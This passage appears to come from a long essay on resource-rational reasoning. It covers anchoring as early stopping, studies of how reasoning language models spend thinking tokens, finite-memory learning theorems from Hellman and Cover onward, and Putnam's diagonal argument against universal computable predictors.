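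Relying on one sample is dangerous when an unlikely outcome would be catastrophic. In Russian roulette, the gun fires with probability one in six. A player who imagines one outcome has an 83% chance of not imagining the gun firing, and a player who imagines seven still has a 28% chance. Vul and colleagues suggest that a reasoner who takes few samples could sample dangerous possibilities more often than their probability warrants.

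Their argument also assumes that the reasoner can draw a true sample from its posterior. After surprising evidence, though, producing even one usable sample can take a huge number of simulated runs, so a reasoner might be right to want only one sample and still lack the resources to produce it.

### Anchoring as stopping early

Programs often get around this problem with a method called Markov chain Monte Carlo. The program starts from a guess and repeatedly proposes small random changes to it. A rule for accepting or rejecting these changes ensures that, in the long run, the program visits each value in proportion to its posterior probability. Its early positions still depend on the starting guess, so statisticians usually discard them. A reasoner in a hurry may have to stop sooner, but Lieder, Griffiths and Goodman (2012), in *Burn-in, bias, and the rationality of anchoring*, found that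 fairly accurate decisions are possible well before the chain has settled. When time is valuable, the best policy can be to stop while the estimate is still biased toward the starting guess.

Psychologists call a human bias of this form anchoring. In a 1974 experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune and asked people whether the share of African countries in the United Nations was above or below the number it showed. People then estimated the share, and those who had seen a high number gave higher estimates. Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people start from the number and adjust, but not far enough. If limited adjustment is a sensible way to save time, people should adjust less when saving time matters more, and adjust more when accuracy matters more.

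Lieder, Griffiths and Huys (2018), in *Empirical evidence for resource-rational anchoring and adjustment*, tested this prediction online. Participants saw ten examples of when a bus had left and then predicted when a commuter would board it. Each prediction was worth up to 100 points. In some rounds participants lost 30 points for every second they took, in some they lost 10 points for every unit of error, and in others both or neither. The stakes were tiny, since 100 points were worth one cent. Lieder and colleagues estimated how far each person moved from a starting guess toward the true departure time. For the 24 people who had understood the task, the averages were:

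| | Errors cost nothing | Errors cost points |
|---|---|---|
| Time costs nothing | 43.6% | 57.8% |
| Time costs points | 19.6% | 42.5% |

Both effects are large and in the predicted direction. The absolute percentages are harder to interpret because the true departure times were partly random. Even a perfect forecaster would have guessed too high for the shortest delays and too low for the longest, which looks like incomplete adjustment. Comparing the four conditions avoids most of this problem, because everyone did all four in random order.

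In that experiment Lieder and colleagues had to infer people's starting guesses. In a second one, with 43 usable participants, they supplied a starting number by first asking whether the commuter would leave before or after a certain time. Predicted delays averaged about 12 minutes when that time was late and 10 when it was early, and charging for time again reduced people's adjustments. Because both experiments used only two levels of each cost, we cannot tell from them whether people adjust how much they think gradually as the cost of thinking changes or merely switch between a fast mode and a slow one.

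*The anchoring bias reflects rational use of cognitive resources* (Lieder, 2017) also reviews findings that are more mixed. Time pressure, mental load and alcohol all make people adjust less, as the early-stopping account predicts. But paying people for accuracy has often failed to reduce the influence of a number supplied by an experimenter. Some psychologists concluded that such numbers instead influence people by bringing to mind facts that fit them. Later experiments found that payment does help when people know which direction to adjust in.

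Early stopping also does not explain why people would start from a number on a wheel of fortune. Lieder answers that when someone asks in conversation whether a quantity is above some figure, the figure is usually a clue to the answer. This is plausible for most questions, but Tversky and Kahneman's participants could see that a wheel had produced their figure. So the adjustment may be resource-rational even when the choice of starting point is not.

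### Human limits and machine limits

Griffiths argues that human intelligence has its particular character because people have limited time, computation and communication. A person has less than a million hours of experience to learn from and one brain to process it with, and cannot copy what is in that brain into another.

A machine may have none of these limits. The language model GPT-3 learned from over 400 billion tokens of text, where a token is a word or a piece of one. A person speaking without pause at 150 words a minute would need more than 5,000 years to say that much. Engineers can also copy what one system has learned directly into another. Griffiths uses the Rubik's cube to show the effect of computation. A computer can solve any position in at most 20 moves using an enormous stored table. The fastest human solvers need around 50, but their methods fit in a short booklet. These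 solvers work through subgoals such as completing one side, which a machine that can plan the whole solution does not need.

The same limits affect how each kind of agent should handle evidence. A learner needs strong prior assumptions that point toward the right answer when it has little data, but can often do without them when it has a lot. Engineers have generally found it easier to collect more data than to design good assumptions.

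When communication is limited, a population can also carry out Bayesian reasoning that no individual in it performs. Griffiths describes a population in which each person holds a single hypothesis and each new generation tends to learn from those whose hypotheses best explained the latest evidence. Over many people, the share holding each hypothesis approximates the Bayesian posterior. This procedure matches a standard computer algorithm called a particle filter. Relying on one sample is therefore less worrying in a group than alone, provided that the members learn from one another in this way.

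Griffiths expects machines to resemble people where they share people's limits. His clearest case is a space probe that must act alone, with little power and a slow radio link to Earth. The contrast between human and machine limits fits language models less neatly now than in 2020. They still learn from far more text than anyone could read, but many of them also think at length before they answer, which takes time and money on every question. The value of a computation therefore now matters in practice for these models.

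### Do language models think longer when it pays?

Developers train some language models, called "reasoning models", to write out their working at length before answering. In *Are More Tokens Rational?*, Hu, Roshan and Varma (2026) asked whether such models use their effort sensibly even without being trained to economize. They tested two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3-Next Thinking, and two related models without the same reasoning training, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen3-Next Instruct.

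Each of the 3,000 problems listed between 3 and 16 yes-or-no variables and a series of trials with their outcomes. Two of the variables determined the outcome through a known logical function, and the model had to find that pair. It could check one pair after another against all the trials, or go through the trials one at a time, eliminating the pairs that didn't fit. Elimination is faster for some functions than for others. With 16 variables there are 120 pairs. If the outcome is positive only when both variables are "yes", a positive trial in which eight variables are "yes" leaves 28 pairs. If it is positive when exactly one of the two is "yes" (XOR), the same trial leaves 64.

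The models mostly checked pairs when there were few variables and turned to elimination as the number grew. They did so less for XOR, and the Qwen models hardly at all. These results are too weak to be the "compelling evidence" Hu and colleagues see in them that resource rationality emerges without any reward for economy. Task complexity explained the models' choice of strategy only weakly (a pseudo-R² of 0.16, on a scale where 1 would be a perfect fit). The strategies were classified by another language model, which agreed with human labels on 86% of a test set. More importantly, the experiment did not penalize thinking. The models wrote more on bigger problems, but almost any method that works would require that. To find out whether a reasoner weighs gains against penalties, one has to change the penalties while keeping the problem the same, as Lieder and colleagues did with their bus predictions.

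### Exams with one budget for every question

In *Thinking Hard, Not Smart*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave models exams of 5, 10 or 20 mathematics questions, with 50 exams of each length. Every question showed how many points it was worth, and the questions in an exam shared a single budget of thinking tokens. A model could take the questions in any order, skip some and come back to others. Using a token on one question meant giving up the points it could have earned on another, so a good strategy starts with the questions that offer the most points per token and gives up on those that turn out too hard.

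The seven models were two small DeepSeek-R1 models, three Qwen3 models and preview versions of DeepSeek-V4 Flash and Pro. All of them mainly worked through the questions in the order they appeared, with a correlation of 0.68 between a question's place in the exam and the order in which the models worked on it. They used fewer tokens on later questions, especially in longer exams, where the correlation between place and tokens went from −0.17 with 5 questions to −0.48 with 20. The correlation between a question's points and the tokens used on it was 0.00 with 5 questions and only 0.11 with 20. In the 20-question exams, the five smaller models did serious work on 40% of the questions on average, and DeepSeek-V4 Flash on just 23%.

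Running out of budget would matter less if the models had worked on the questions that earned the most points per token. Fan and colleagues ranked the questions this way by having each model attempt every question separately with up to 40,960 tokens. In one set of 10-question exams, the questions a model had worked on overlapped 59% with the best-ranked ones, the same as random selection would give, and 76% with the earliest ones. About a third of the thinking went to questions that the same model had failed even when it attempted them separately.

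Fan and colleagues also arranged some exams so that the hardest questions came first and were worth the least. The two DeepSeek-V4 models scored 16 to 19 percentage points lower on these than on the same exams with the easy, valuable questions first. Most of the smaller models' scores fell only slightly, though they were low to begin with.

When told to plan how they used their budget, the smaller models did serious work on 54% of the questions in the 20-question exams, up from 40%. But a question's point value still had almost no effect on how they divided the budget, and DeepSeek-V4 Pro followed the order of the page even more closely than before. With a cruder method, which gave each of the 20 questions an equal share of the budget in a separate conversation, all seven models scored higher than with a shared budget, by 5 points on average. With only 5 questions, four of the seven scored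 higher with the shared budget. Separate conversations may explain part of the difference, because they keep questions from interfering with each other.

A smaller test with short computer programs showed the same pattern, with four models following the order of the page almost perfectly (a correlation of 0.99).

These failures are serious for agents that will often have several jobs to do at once, but the set-up may partly explain them. Fan and colleagues asked the models for the highest total score, but ended the prompt by telling them to think through each question carefully, which encourages answering the questions in order. Each model also wrote its reasoning without interruption, so it had to keep track of how much reasoning it had used. The study tested no people, and no models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The results therefore show that a model can be good at single questions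 without being good at rationing its reasoning across several, but they do not show how widespread the problem is among the strongest models.

### Counting letters, and paying for a computation once

A program could avoid some of these decisions if it did easy tasks well without extended thinking. In *Counting on Thinking*, Xue, Wilson and Xiong (2026) tested seven models, most of them from the Qwen and Gemma families, on one of the simplest tasks. The models saw a series of letters, one per turn of a conversation, and then had to name which of two target letters had appeared more often. In the standard version there were 40 letters, and the more frequent one led by about 10%, as in 22 against 18. An agent can solve this by keeping a single running total, adding one for the first letter and subtracting one for the second.

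Each model answered twice from the same conversation, once immediately and once after thinking. In their immediate answers, the models gave the correct letter a probability of about 50% on average, and slightly less in most conditions. Xue and colleagues measured how much each letter had influenced the answer. Every letter should influence a count equally, but the last few influenced the immediate answers far more than the rest. Giving recent evidence extra weight makes sense if the world may have changed since the earlier evidence came in, but it is a mistake in this task, where nothing changes.

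Thinking largely removed the mistake. The models gave better answers and weighted the letters almost equally. In the transcripts that Xue and colleagues examined, the models went back through the letters and wrote out a new count. How much they wrote depended much more on the number of letters than on how close the two totals were. This doesn't indicate poor judgment, since a full count takes about the same effort whether the result is 22 to 18 or 24 to 16, but having to recount every time is wasteful.

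Doing a computation once, during learning, and then reusing the result is called amortization. A program that plays the urn game a million times can work out the two possible posteriors, 2/3 and 2/7, before it starts and then look them up. If learning the shortcut takes L units of computation, each full calculation takes c and each use of the shortcut takes s, the shortcut saves computation overall after L / (c − s) uses. Icard's simulated agent, which learned a straight line from noisy readings to estimates, amortized its Bayesian calculation. So does a computer that stores the solution to every position of the Rubik's cube. A person who reuses one sample for several decisions saves computation in a similar way on a small scale, but the decisions will then share the same errors.

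Griffiths suggests that evolution has done something similar for people. In machine learning, metalearning trains a system on many related tasks so that it can learn a new one from little data. An outer loop slowly adjusts the system's starting assumptions, and an inner loop uses them to learn each task quickly. Evolution would correspond to the outer loop and an individual's learning to the inner one, so each person would be born with starting assumptions that evolution had already adjusted.

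Xue and colleagues tried to get models to amortize counting by having them play ten games in one conversation and telling them after each whether they had been right. Over the ten games, the models' immediate answers instead got worse and relied even more on recent letters, while the models became more confident. Xue and colleagues contrast this with humans and animals, who add up evidence of this kind automatically. But the experiment is a weak test of whether models can learn to do the same, because ten games within a conversation don't change a model's parameters and are far fewer than the roughly 100,000 trials Icard's much simpler agent needed to learn its line. Training models on many counting games might still work.

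An agent can also start working before it knows the question. Zhang (2026), in *Intelligence Under Time Constraints*, gives an invented example in which four blocks of text arrive over three seconds and an answer is due at 4.5 seconds. If the question comes only at the fourth second, a program that waits for it finishes at 5.25 seconds, which is too late. A program that indexes everything as it arrives finishes on time whatever the question is, but uses 3.25 seconds of processing instead of 1.25. A program limited to 2.75 seconds of processing can guess the question and prepare for that one, which succeeds 60% of the time. Such preparation is valuable when deadlines are tight and processing is plentiful, and wasteful when the reverse is true.

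### Training against the cost of thinking

Another approach is to charge a model for its thinking during training. Oh and Gobet describe a method of this kind by Nicolò De Sabbata and colleagues. A model receives a question x and writes a chain of reasoning z, and its reward is

log P(y | z, x) − log P(y | x) − γ × (number of tokens in z),

where y is the correct answer and P is the probability that the model gives it. The first two terms measure how much the reasoning raised the probability of the correct answer. The constant γ (gamma) is the price of a token. The whole expression is a value of computation, with probability on the correct answer taking the place of a better decision.

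Suppose the reward is reduced by 0.001 for each token and the model writes 500 of them. On a hard question, the reasoning raises the probability of the correct answer from 0.05 to 0.80. The gain in log probability is log 16, or about 2.77, so the reward is 2.27. On an easy question, the reasoning raises the probability from 0.90 to 0.95. The gain is about 0.05 and the reward is −0.45, so the model would have done better to answer at once. According to Oh and Gobet, models trained in this way write less on easy problems and more on hard ones. Hu and colleagues' models also wrote more on bigger problems, but here we know why the models write less on easy ones, since tokens that do not help enough lower the reward.

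The method also avoids the regress of deciding how long to spend deciding. Training has already shaped when the model tends to stop, so the model does not need to calculate the value of each further step as it works.

But those habits reflect the token penalty that the designer chose. A single value of γ sets a single trade-off between tokens and accuracy, and the examples above show how much the right trade-off can vary. The formula also rewards an improvement on a trivial question as much as one on a question where a mistake would be dangerous, unless the designer adds a weight for the stakes. In an exam with a shared token budget, the right penalty also depends on the other questions, so it should be higher when 20 questions share the budget than when 5 do. Fan and colleagues mention a newer method, ROI-Reasoning, that comes closer to this situation. It trains models to solve or skip questions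 under one overall token limit, although they still have to take the questions in a fixed order.

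## A learner with only a few memory states

A learner can be short of memory, just as the mail sorter was short of time and the models that took exams were short of thinking tokens. Suppose that evidence keeps arriving forever and there is no deadline, but the learner can carry only a few bits of information from one observation to the next. Martin Hellman and Thomas Cover worked out in 1970 how accurate such a learner can be. Economists have since used their result to argue that several well-known human biases could come from making good use of a small memory.

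### Two coins and m memory states

Someone picks one of two coins at random. The "heads coin" lands heads with probability 0.6 and the "tails coin" with probability 0.4. The learner watches an endless series of flips and has to say which coin is being flipped. An ideal Bayesian needs to remember only the number of heads minus the number of tails, because each head multiplies the odds on the heads coin by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 and each tail divides them by 1.5. But this difference can grow without limit, so no memory of fixed size can always hold it.

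Hellman and Cover (1970), in *Learning with Finite Memory*, gave the learner m memory states instead. A memory state is one of the things the memory can hold, such as "fairly sure it is the heads coin", and a memory of b bits has 2ᵇ of them. After each flip, the learner follows a rule f:

new memory state = f(old memory state, latest flip).

A second rule attaches a guess to each memory state. Such a device is a finite automaton, which has a finite set of states, a fixed rule for moving between them on each input, and an output for each state. The rule f may involve chance, but it may not change over time, because a learner that treated the thousandth flip differently from the first would have to remember how many flips it had seen. Machines that rely on an external clock to vary their rules can succeed with very few states. According to the survey *Statistical Inference with Limited Memory*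 (2023), Cover had earlier designed one with four memory states whose error falls to zero, and Jack Koplowitz designed one with three.

Let g be the largest likelihood ratio that a single observation can have, divided by the smallest. For the coins, a head has a ratio of 3/2 and a tail 2/3, so g = 2.25. If the two hypotheses are equally likely at the start, the long-run probability of error cannot be lower than

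1 / (1 + g^((m−1)/2)),

and some rules come as close to this as one likes. With the two coins, the minimum is 0.40 for two memory states, 0.23 for four and 0.03 for ten. A Bayesian with unlimited memory gets down to the ten-state figure after about 90 flips and keeps improving. The ten-state learner never does better, however many flips it sees.

To prove the limit, one compares how much time the learner spends in each memory state under the two coins. For each memory state, divide the share of time the learner spends there with the heads coin by the share with the tails coin. When the memory states are arranged in order of this ratio, it can grow by at most a factor of g from one to the next, because no single flip separates the hypotheses any better than that. The two ends therefore differ by at most g^(m−1). If a is the probability of error with the heads coin and b the probability with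 the tails coin, it follows that

ab ≥ (1 − a)(1 − b) / g^(m−1).

Setting a equal to b gives the formula above.

A small memory helps even less when one hypothesis is more probable from the start. If the heads coin has a prior of 0.8, a learner that always guesses "heads coin" is wrong 20% of the time. By Hellman and Cover's general formula, a learner with two memory states cannot improve on this, and one with three can reduce the error only to 19.7%.

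### Why the best learner seldom changes its mind

The obvious rule is to arrange the memory states in a line, move up one on heads and down one on tails, and stay put when there is nowhere further to go. Hellman and Cover improved on this rule by having the learner leave an end state only with some small probability when an opposing flip arrives. The table shows the resulting chance of error for the two coins if the learner starts in the middle.

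| Chance of leaving an end state on an opposing flip | 3 memory states | 5 memory states | 9 memory states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.368 | 0.275 | 0.142 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.309 | 0.167 | 0.040 |
| Approaching 0 | 0.308 | 0.165 | 0.038 |
| Exactly 0 | 0.400 | 0.308 | 0.165 |

Guesses from the middle of the line are the least reliable, so the learner gains by spending little time there. But if it never leaves an end state, its final answer depends on which end it reaches first, and nine memory states are no better than five. A small chance of leaving lets the learner correct itself. It leaves the wrong end more often than the right one, because flips that favor the other end are more common there, and once it leaves, it is also more likely to reach the other end. The error keeps falling as the chance of leaving approaches zero but jumps up at zero itself, so there is no best rule, because a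 smaller nonzero chance always does better.

When observations vary in strength, the best rule also ignores most of them. Suppose that 10% of a sensor's readings are strong and right nine times in ten, while the rest are weak and right six times in ten. A learner with two memory states that always adopts the latest reading is wrong 37% of the time. If it changes state only in response to strong readings, it is wrong 10% of the time, which is the minimum for two memory states. A weak reading can do harm because the learner has to overwrite its stored information to record it.

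This advice depends on the learner getting plenty more evidence. A learner that must decide after one reading is right 63% of the time if it believes whatever the sensor shows, but only 54% if it ignores weak readings and guesses instead.

The learner also needs a source of randomness, which it uses as a substitute for memory. A machine without one can imitate a rare event by waiting for a long run of heads or tails, but it has to use memory states to count the run. Hellman and Cover (1971), in *On Memory Saved by Randomization*, proved that for any memory size there are problems on which every deterministic machine of that size does little better than guessing, while a randomized machine with two memory states is almost always right. But Hellman (1972), in *The Effects of Randomization on Finite-Memory Decision Schemes*, showed that for any one problem a fixed number of extra bits more than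 makes up for the lack of randomness. A machine with megabytes to spare can therefore usually do without randomness.

### A decision that could come at any moment

In *Bounded Memory and Biases in Information Processing* (Wilson, 2003), this learner must choose an action when the evidence stops, which happens with a fixed probability η (eta) at the start of each period. When it stops, the learner must act on its current memory state. It gets 1 for the right action and 0 for the wrong one. If η is close to zero, the learner expects a long series of signals but never knows which will be the last.

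Wilson proved that, with three or more memory states and a small η, the best rule has the shape just described. The learner starts in the middle and moves one step with each signal, or only with the two strongest kinds of signal if there are several. It leaves an end state with a probability that shrinks as η does, but much more slowly. When the decision comes, the learner is almost certainly in an end state and has almost certainly had time to cross from one end to the other. As η approaches zero, the learner's chance of error approaches Hellman and Cover's minimum.

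How rarely the learner should leave an end state depends on how many flips it will see. With five memory states, a learner that leaves an end state once in a hundred opposing flips will be wrong about 17% of the time after a few thousand flips. After only 30 flips, it is wrong about 30% of the time, slightly more often than the simple counter that always responds, which is wrong 27.5% of the time.

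Over a short series of coin tosses, this learner looks like a person with confirmation bias, who discounts evidence that conflicts with an opinion already formed. With three memory states, a single head moves it to the top state, where it may stay through a long run of tails. Early evidence therefore counts for more than late evidence at first, but over a very long series the most recent evidence counts for more.

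A three-state learner's confidence also looks wrong. Over the long run, it should have a credence of 0.69 in the heads coin when it is in its top state. A Bayesian who has seen one head has a credence of 0.6, so the learner is overconfident if it has seen only one head. But 0.69 is the highest credence its memory can represent, so it will be underconfident after seeing 20 more heads than tails. Wilson connects this with experiments in which people draw overly strong conclusions from small samples and overly weak ones from large samples.

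Two people who follow the same rule can see the same evidence and end up disagreeing more. In a 1979 experiment, Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper gave 24 supporters and 24 opponents of capital punishment the same studies on whether it deters crime, and nearly all of them became more convinced of what they already believed. Wilson imagines two readers with five memory states each, from 1, the strongest belief that capital punishment does not deter crime, to 5, the strongest belief that it does. They read four reports that find, in order, no deterrence, deterrence, deterrence and no deterrence. The first reader starts at 2, drops to 1 and most likely stays there. The second starts at 4, moves to 3, 4 and 5, and most likely stays there. Both end up with more extreme beliefs, even though two reports support each side.

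The readers in Wilson's model agree on what each report shows and differ only in whether they change their beliefs in response. Lord and his colleagues, by contrast, concluded that their participants seemed to interpret the studies themselves in ways that protected their beliefs. The model therefore reproduces the outcome of the experiment without the mechanism that the experimenters proposed. It also requires people to have very few memory states for a given question, since the biases fade as the number grows. Wilson does show that this kind of behavior is not enough to establish that a reasoner handles evidence badly.

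### When a small machine can follow Bayes' rule

Wilson's learner cannot choose when the evidence stops. *Learning with Limited Memory* (Chatterjee and Hu, 2021) lets the learner stop whenever it chooses, but each further signal reduces the value of being right by a fixed percentage. A Bayesian with unlimited memory would continue until its credence crossed an upper or a lower threshold and then act. Since it almost always stops after a finite number of signals, one might expect a large enough finite automaton to match its behavior.

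A learner with only a few memory states can act as a Bayesian would in two kinds of environment. In the first, a single signal settles the question, as when a crash proves that a program has a fault. The learner only has to count uneventful tests until it is confident enough to stop. In the second, the ratio of the signals' strengths is a ratio of whole numbers, with strength defined as the logarithm of a signal's likelihood ratio. If high and low signals are equally strong, the learner only has to remember the difference between their counts. If a Bayesian would act on a lead of three in either direction, five memory states are enough, one for each lead from −2 to 2. If a high signal is exactly twice as strong as a low one, the learner can count each high signal twice.

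Chatterjee and Hu prove that in almost every other environment with two signals, no finite automaton can reproduce the Bayesian's decisions, provided the learner is patient enough for the problem not to be trivial. When the ratio is sufficiently irregular, different series of signals keep producing slightly different credences, and the learner would need infinitely many categories to track the differences that affect its decision.

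The best rule for a limited memory is often simple. Chatterjee and Hu compare it to Benjamin Franklin's advice to list the pros and cons of a choice and cross out those of about equal weight. In their numerical example, the learner has a prior of 0.56 in the "high" hypothesis, and each signal reduces the payoff by 8.6%. If the two signals are equally strong, the best rule is to act as soon as high signals lead by one or low signals lead by two. This rule remains best as long as a high signal is no more than 1.65 times as strong as a low one. Above a ratio of 1.85, the learner should treat one high signal as canceling two low ones. Between 1.65 and 1.85, it should choose at random whether a high signal cancels one low signal or two. Near a ratio of 1, even a somewhat larger memory would not change the best rule.

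An agent can thus be right to round off the strength of its evidence, even though the resulting credences differ from those Bayes' rule would give. It should also ignore nearly uninformative signals, because they are too weak to move it to another memory state.

Remembering less can be harmless when the world changes. In *Learning in Hidden Markov Models with Bounded Memory*, Monte and Said (2010) studied a learner that guesses again in every period while the truth occasionally switches. Suppose each signal is right with probability r and the truth switches with probability s. If s is at least r(1 − r), a learner with one bit of memory does exactly as well as a full Bayesian by believing the latest signal. For the two coins, the threshold is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. If someone secretly swaps the coins between flips 24% of the time, old flips are so out of date that neither learner can name the current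 coin more than about 55% of the time. Monte and Said also found that the best symmetric rule for two memory states is deterministic if the world can change at all, since reluctance to change state helps only when the learner has time to be slow.

### More possibilities than memory

All these learners choose between two hypotheses. *Learning in a Small/Big World* (Leung, 2026) allows any number N of possible states of the world and M memory states. A world is small if N/M is small and big otherwise, so the same problem can be a small world for one agent and big for another with fewer memory states.

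With more than two possibilities, the learner may do best to give up on some of them. Suppose a machine has one of three equally likely faults, and each test points to the true fault k times as often as to either of the others. A technician has three memory states. She could use one for each fault and always believe the latest test, which makes her right with probability

k / (k + 2).

Or she could ignore the third fault and use all three memory states to tell the first two apart, leaving the end states only rarely. Her chance of being right is then close to

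(2/3) × k² / (1 + k²).

With k = 2, the first method is right 50% of the time and the second about 53%. With k = 4, the first is right about 67% of the time and the second about 63%. The second method is better whenever k is between 1 and 3, although it always fails when the machine has the third fault. The third fault is no less likely or important than the others, but noisy evidence spread over three memory states is too weak to support three diagnoses.

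When the possibilities are not alike, the best ones to ignore are improbable, unimportant or hard to tell apart from another. Leung suggests that ignoring possibilities in this way could look like overconfidence. A worker who is nearly sure of his own ability may use all his memory to learn about his teammate's, and so never consider that a string of bad results might be his own fault.

In small worlds these effects disappear. If the environment stays the same and M grows, the learner's loss compared with a Bayesian shrinks at least exponentially in M/N, and a good enough learner ignores nothing. If N and M both grow without limit and M grows no faster than N, under some general conditions a learner using any rule neglects all but a vanishing share of the possibilities. If the prior is also spread fairly evenly over the possibilities, the learner is almost always wrong. Two learners with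 the same prior and the same endless evidence can disagree forever just because one has more memory. Leung proves this with an extreme case, in which one learner has one memory state and the other has two.

Leung also compares a well-designed memory with one that stores the last few signals exactly and applies Bayes' rule to them. A million memory states can hold only the last six signals if there are 10 kinds of signal, and only the last two if there are 1,000. A memory that records how strongly the evidence favors each hypothesis avoids this problem because the space it needs depends on the number of hypotheses, not the variety of signals.

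The comparison bears on language-model agents, which can read only a limited amount of text at a time. On a long job, such an agent may drop its oldest messages, which is like storing only the last few signals. Or it may replace them with a summary, and later write a new summary from the old one and whatever has happened since. The second method has the same form as Hellman and Cover's rule f. Leung's result supports this method, as long as the summary tracks the evidence for each hypothesis still under consideration and not just the most recent events.

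What such a summary should leave out depends on the agent's task. An instruction to keep only decisive findings suits an agent that will see many more of them, but an agent that must answer soon should keep weak evidence too, as in the sensor example. The theorems assume a learner that follows its rule exactly, so they are little help in predicting how well a language model would carry out either instruction. A language model may misstate its findings in the summary, and its updating may also get worse over a long interaction. The number of memory states is hardly the obstacle, since even a 200-token summary can take far more than a million different values.

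### Bayesian design or a different norm?

A learner with only a few memory states can seem to violate Bayes' rule because it cannot store the credence the rule gives. For example, a learner might have three memory states, which stand for credences of 0.31, 0.50 and 0.69 in the heads coin. If it is at 0.69 and sees tails, Bayes' rule would lower its credence to 0.60. The learner stays at 0.69 because it has no state for 0.60.

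Wilson shows that the learner makes no mistake by staying. At that moment it knows only its memory state and the latest flip. Given the credence that Bayes' rule yields from these, no other move would give it a higher expected payoff, assuming that it follows its usual rule from then on. At an end state, the learner is exactly indifferent between staying and moving, so it can leave the choice to chance. The published version of the article, Wilson (2014), describes the agent as "a Bayesian decision-maker with a finite memory".

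On this reading, the theory is a Bayesian design for a limited memory. The designer has a prior over the hypotheses and picks the rule with the highest expected payoff. The credence attached to each memory state is the probability of the hypothesis given that the learner is in that state. The rule looks non-Bayesian only if one expects each credence to follow from the previous one. Bayes' rule applies when an agent gains evidence, but this learner also loses evidence, because once it has settled back into the top memory state it no longer knows that it has just seen a tail. If it knows only that it is in the top state, its correct credence is 0.69.

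However, the designer's plan and the learner's own judgment are not guaranteed to agree. Wilson's proof requires the chance of stopping to be the same in every period, so that the learner can infer nothing about how much time has passed, and a payoff that does not lose value with delay. With a fixed deadline, the learner might sometimes work out that the end was near and would then want to depart from the plan.

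This is also arguably a different norm, at least for procedures. With five memory states, a learner that responds to every flip is wrong 27.5% of the time, while one that ignores nearly all opposing flips in the end states is wrong about 17% of the time. Advising the learner to imitate a Bayesian at each step would therefore make it less accurate. *Why Be Random?* adds that a random device helps an agent with finite memory even if the agent is ideal in every other way. An agent with unlimited memory has no reason to use one, because it never does better by tossing a coin than by taking its best option. The limited learner's departures from Bayes' rule may also leave it open to exploitation. Chatterjee and Hu point out that a sophisticated opponent could exploit even an agent that follows the best rule its memory allows.

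The first interpretation seems stronger, because every argument for the strange behavior is an expected-value calculation with a prior and likelihoods. But this Bayesian reasoning is used to choose the learner's program, as in bounded optimality, and doesn't require the learner to conditionalize step by step. In these theorems, any two learners with the same number of memory states, the same signals and the same chance of stopping have the same best rule, whether they are people or machines.

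An agent can also apply Bayes' rule correctly and still use its memory poorly. *Limited Memory, Learning, and Stochastic Choice* (Fudenberg, Lanzani and Strack, 2026) describes an agent that recalls a few of its past experiences at random each time it makes a choice, and updates on them as if nothing else had happened. If it recalls 20 experiences on average, there is an 82% chance that it recalls no instance of an outcome that occurs 1% of the time. It therefore tends to underweight rare events, and its choices keep fluctuating however much experience it has.

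## A predictor that must be a computer program

Hellman and Cover's learner was limited by its few memory states. Suppose instead that a learner has unlimited memory and unlimited time for each calculation, and is restricted only in that it must be a computer program. An unknown program produces an endless sequence of 0s and 1s, and the learner predicts each bit before seeing it. It learns the sequence if, from some point on, all its predictions are right. Computable learning theory studies which problems of this kind a program can solve.

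A sequence is computable if some program, given any number n, eventually outputs the nth bit. One example is the sequence that has a 1 at every prime-numbered position and a 0 everywhere else.

### Two methods that work without the restriction

If the learner does not have to be a program, the task is easy. Every computable sequence comes from a program, and a program is a finite text, so all the computable sequences fit into one numbered list. A learner by enumeration predicts the next bit from the first sequence on the list that matches every bit so far. Each mistake rules out the sequence the learner was using, so if the true sequence is number 1,000, the learner makes at most 999 mistakes.

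A Bayesian gives every sequence on the list some prior credence and drops the sequences that the bits contradict. If it always predicts the bit it considers likelier, each mistake eliminates at least half of the remaining prior credence. Suppose sequence number k has a prior of 1/(k(k + 1)), so that the priors add up to 1. Sequence 1,000 then has a prior of slightly less than one in a million, and if it is the true sequence, the Bayesian makes at most 19 mistakes. Its credence in the true sequence also approaches 1, whereas enumeration gives no measure of confidence.

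In *Mechanical Turkeys* (2025), Belot examines what happens to these two methods when the learner has to be a program. Some programs run forever without giving an output, and a learner that tries to predict with one of them may get stuck, so it needs a list of programs that give a bit for every n. No program can produce a complete list of those. If one could, another program could use the list to produce a sequence whose nth bit is the opposite of the nth bit of the nth program's sequence. This sequence would be computable but would differ from every sequence on the list, so the list would not be complete.

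### Putnam's diagonal argument

A similar construction defeats every computable predictor, whether or not it uses a list. The philosopher Hilary Putnam published the argument in 1963 as an objection to Rudolf Carnap, who wanted to define by formula how strongly any evidence supports any hypothesis. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) gives a short version. Given any program that always outputs a prediction, we can build a sequence one bit at a time by running the program on the bits so far and adding the opposite of what it predicts. The program is wrong about every bit of this sequence, and the sequence is computable because another program can carry out these steps.

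For example, a predictor might choose whichever bit has been more common so far, and 0 if there is a tie. It gets every bit of the sequence 101010... wrong. A better predictor would notice the alternation, but choosing the opposite of each of its predictions produces a different sequence that it gets entirely wrong. If the predictor outputs probabilities, the method is to choose, at each step, a bit to which the predictor gives a probability of at most 1/2.

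This version assumes that the predictor always answers. If it sometimes ran forever, the program writing the opposite bits would get stuck too. Belot gives a proof that doesn't need this assumption, for a result that Karlis Podnieks published in 1974. If a predictor could learn every computable sequence, after any series of bits there would be some continuation on which it answers. A program can try all the continuations in parallel until the predictor answers on one. It then writes that continuation, followed by the opposite of the predictor's answer, and starts searching again. This produces a computable sequence on which the predictor makes infinitely many mistakes.

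Podnieks also found that a program can succeed on every computable sequence by a weaker standard, which requires only that the proportion of wrong or missing predictions approach zero. After n bits, his predictor considers roughly the first log₂ n programs in a numbered list of all programs, including those that get stuck. It looks for a program that reproduces all the bits so far and gives the next bit. A program that predicts a bit wrongly no longer matches the sequence and is not used again, so the predictor makes at most about 20 wrong predictions in the first million bits. But it may fail to answer until it has seen 2ᴺ bits, where N is the number of the program that produces the sequence, which is about a trillion bits if N is 40.

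Carnap thought Putnam was asking too much. *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine* (Sterkenburg, 2018) describes their disagreement over Putnam's example, the hypothesis that the objects at prime-numbered positions are red. Putnam held that existing scientific methods could establish such a law, so a formula meant to reconstruct those methods should be able to do so too. Carnap replied that no physicist would seriously consider it, and that he himself would consider only laws in which each outcome depends on a fixed number of the outcomes just before it.

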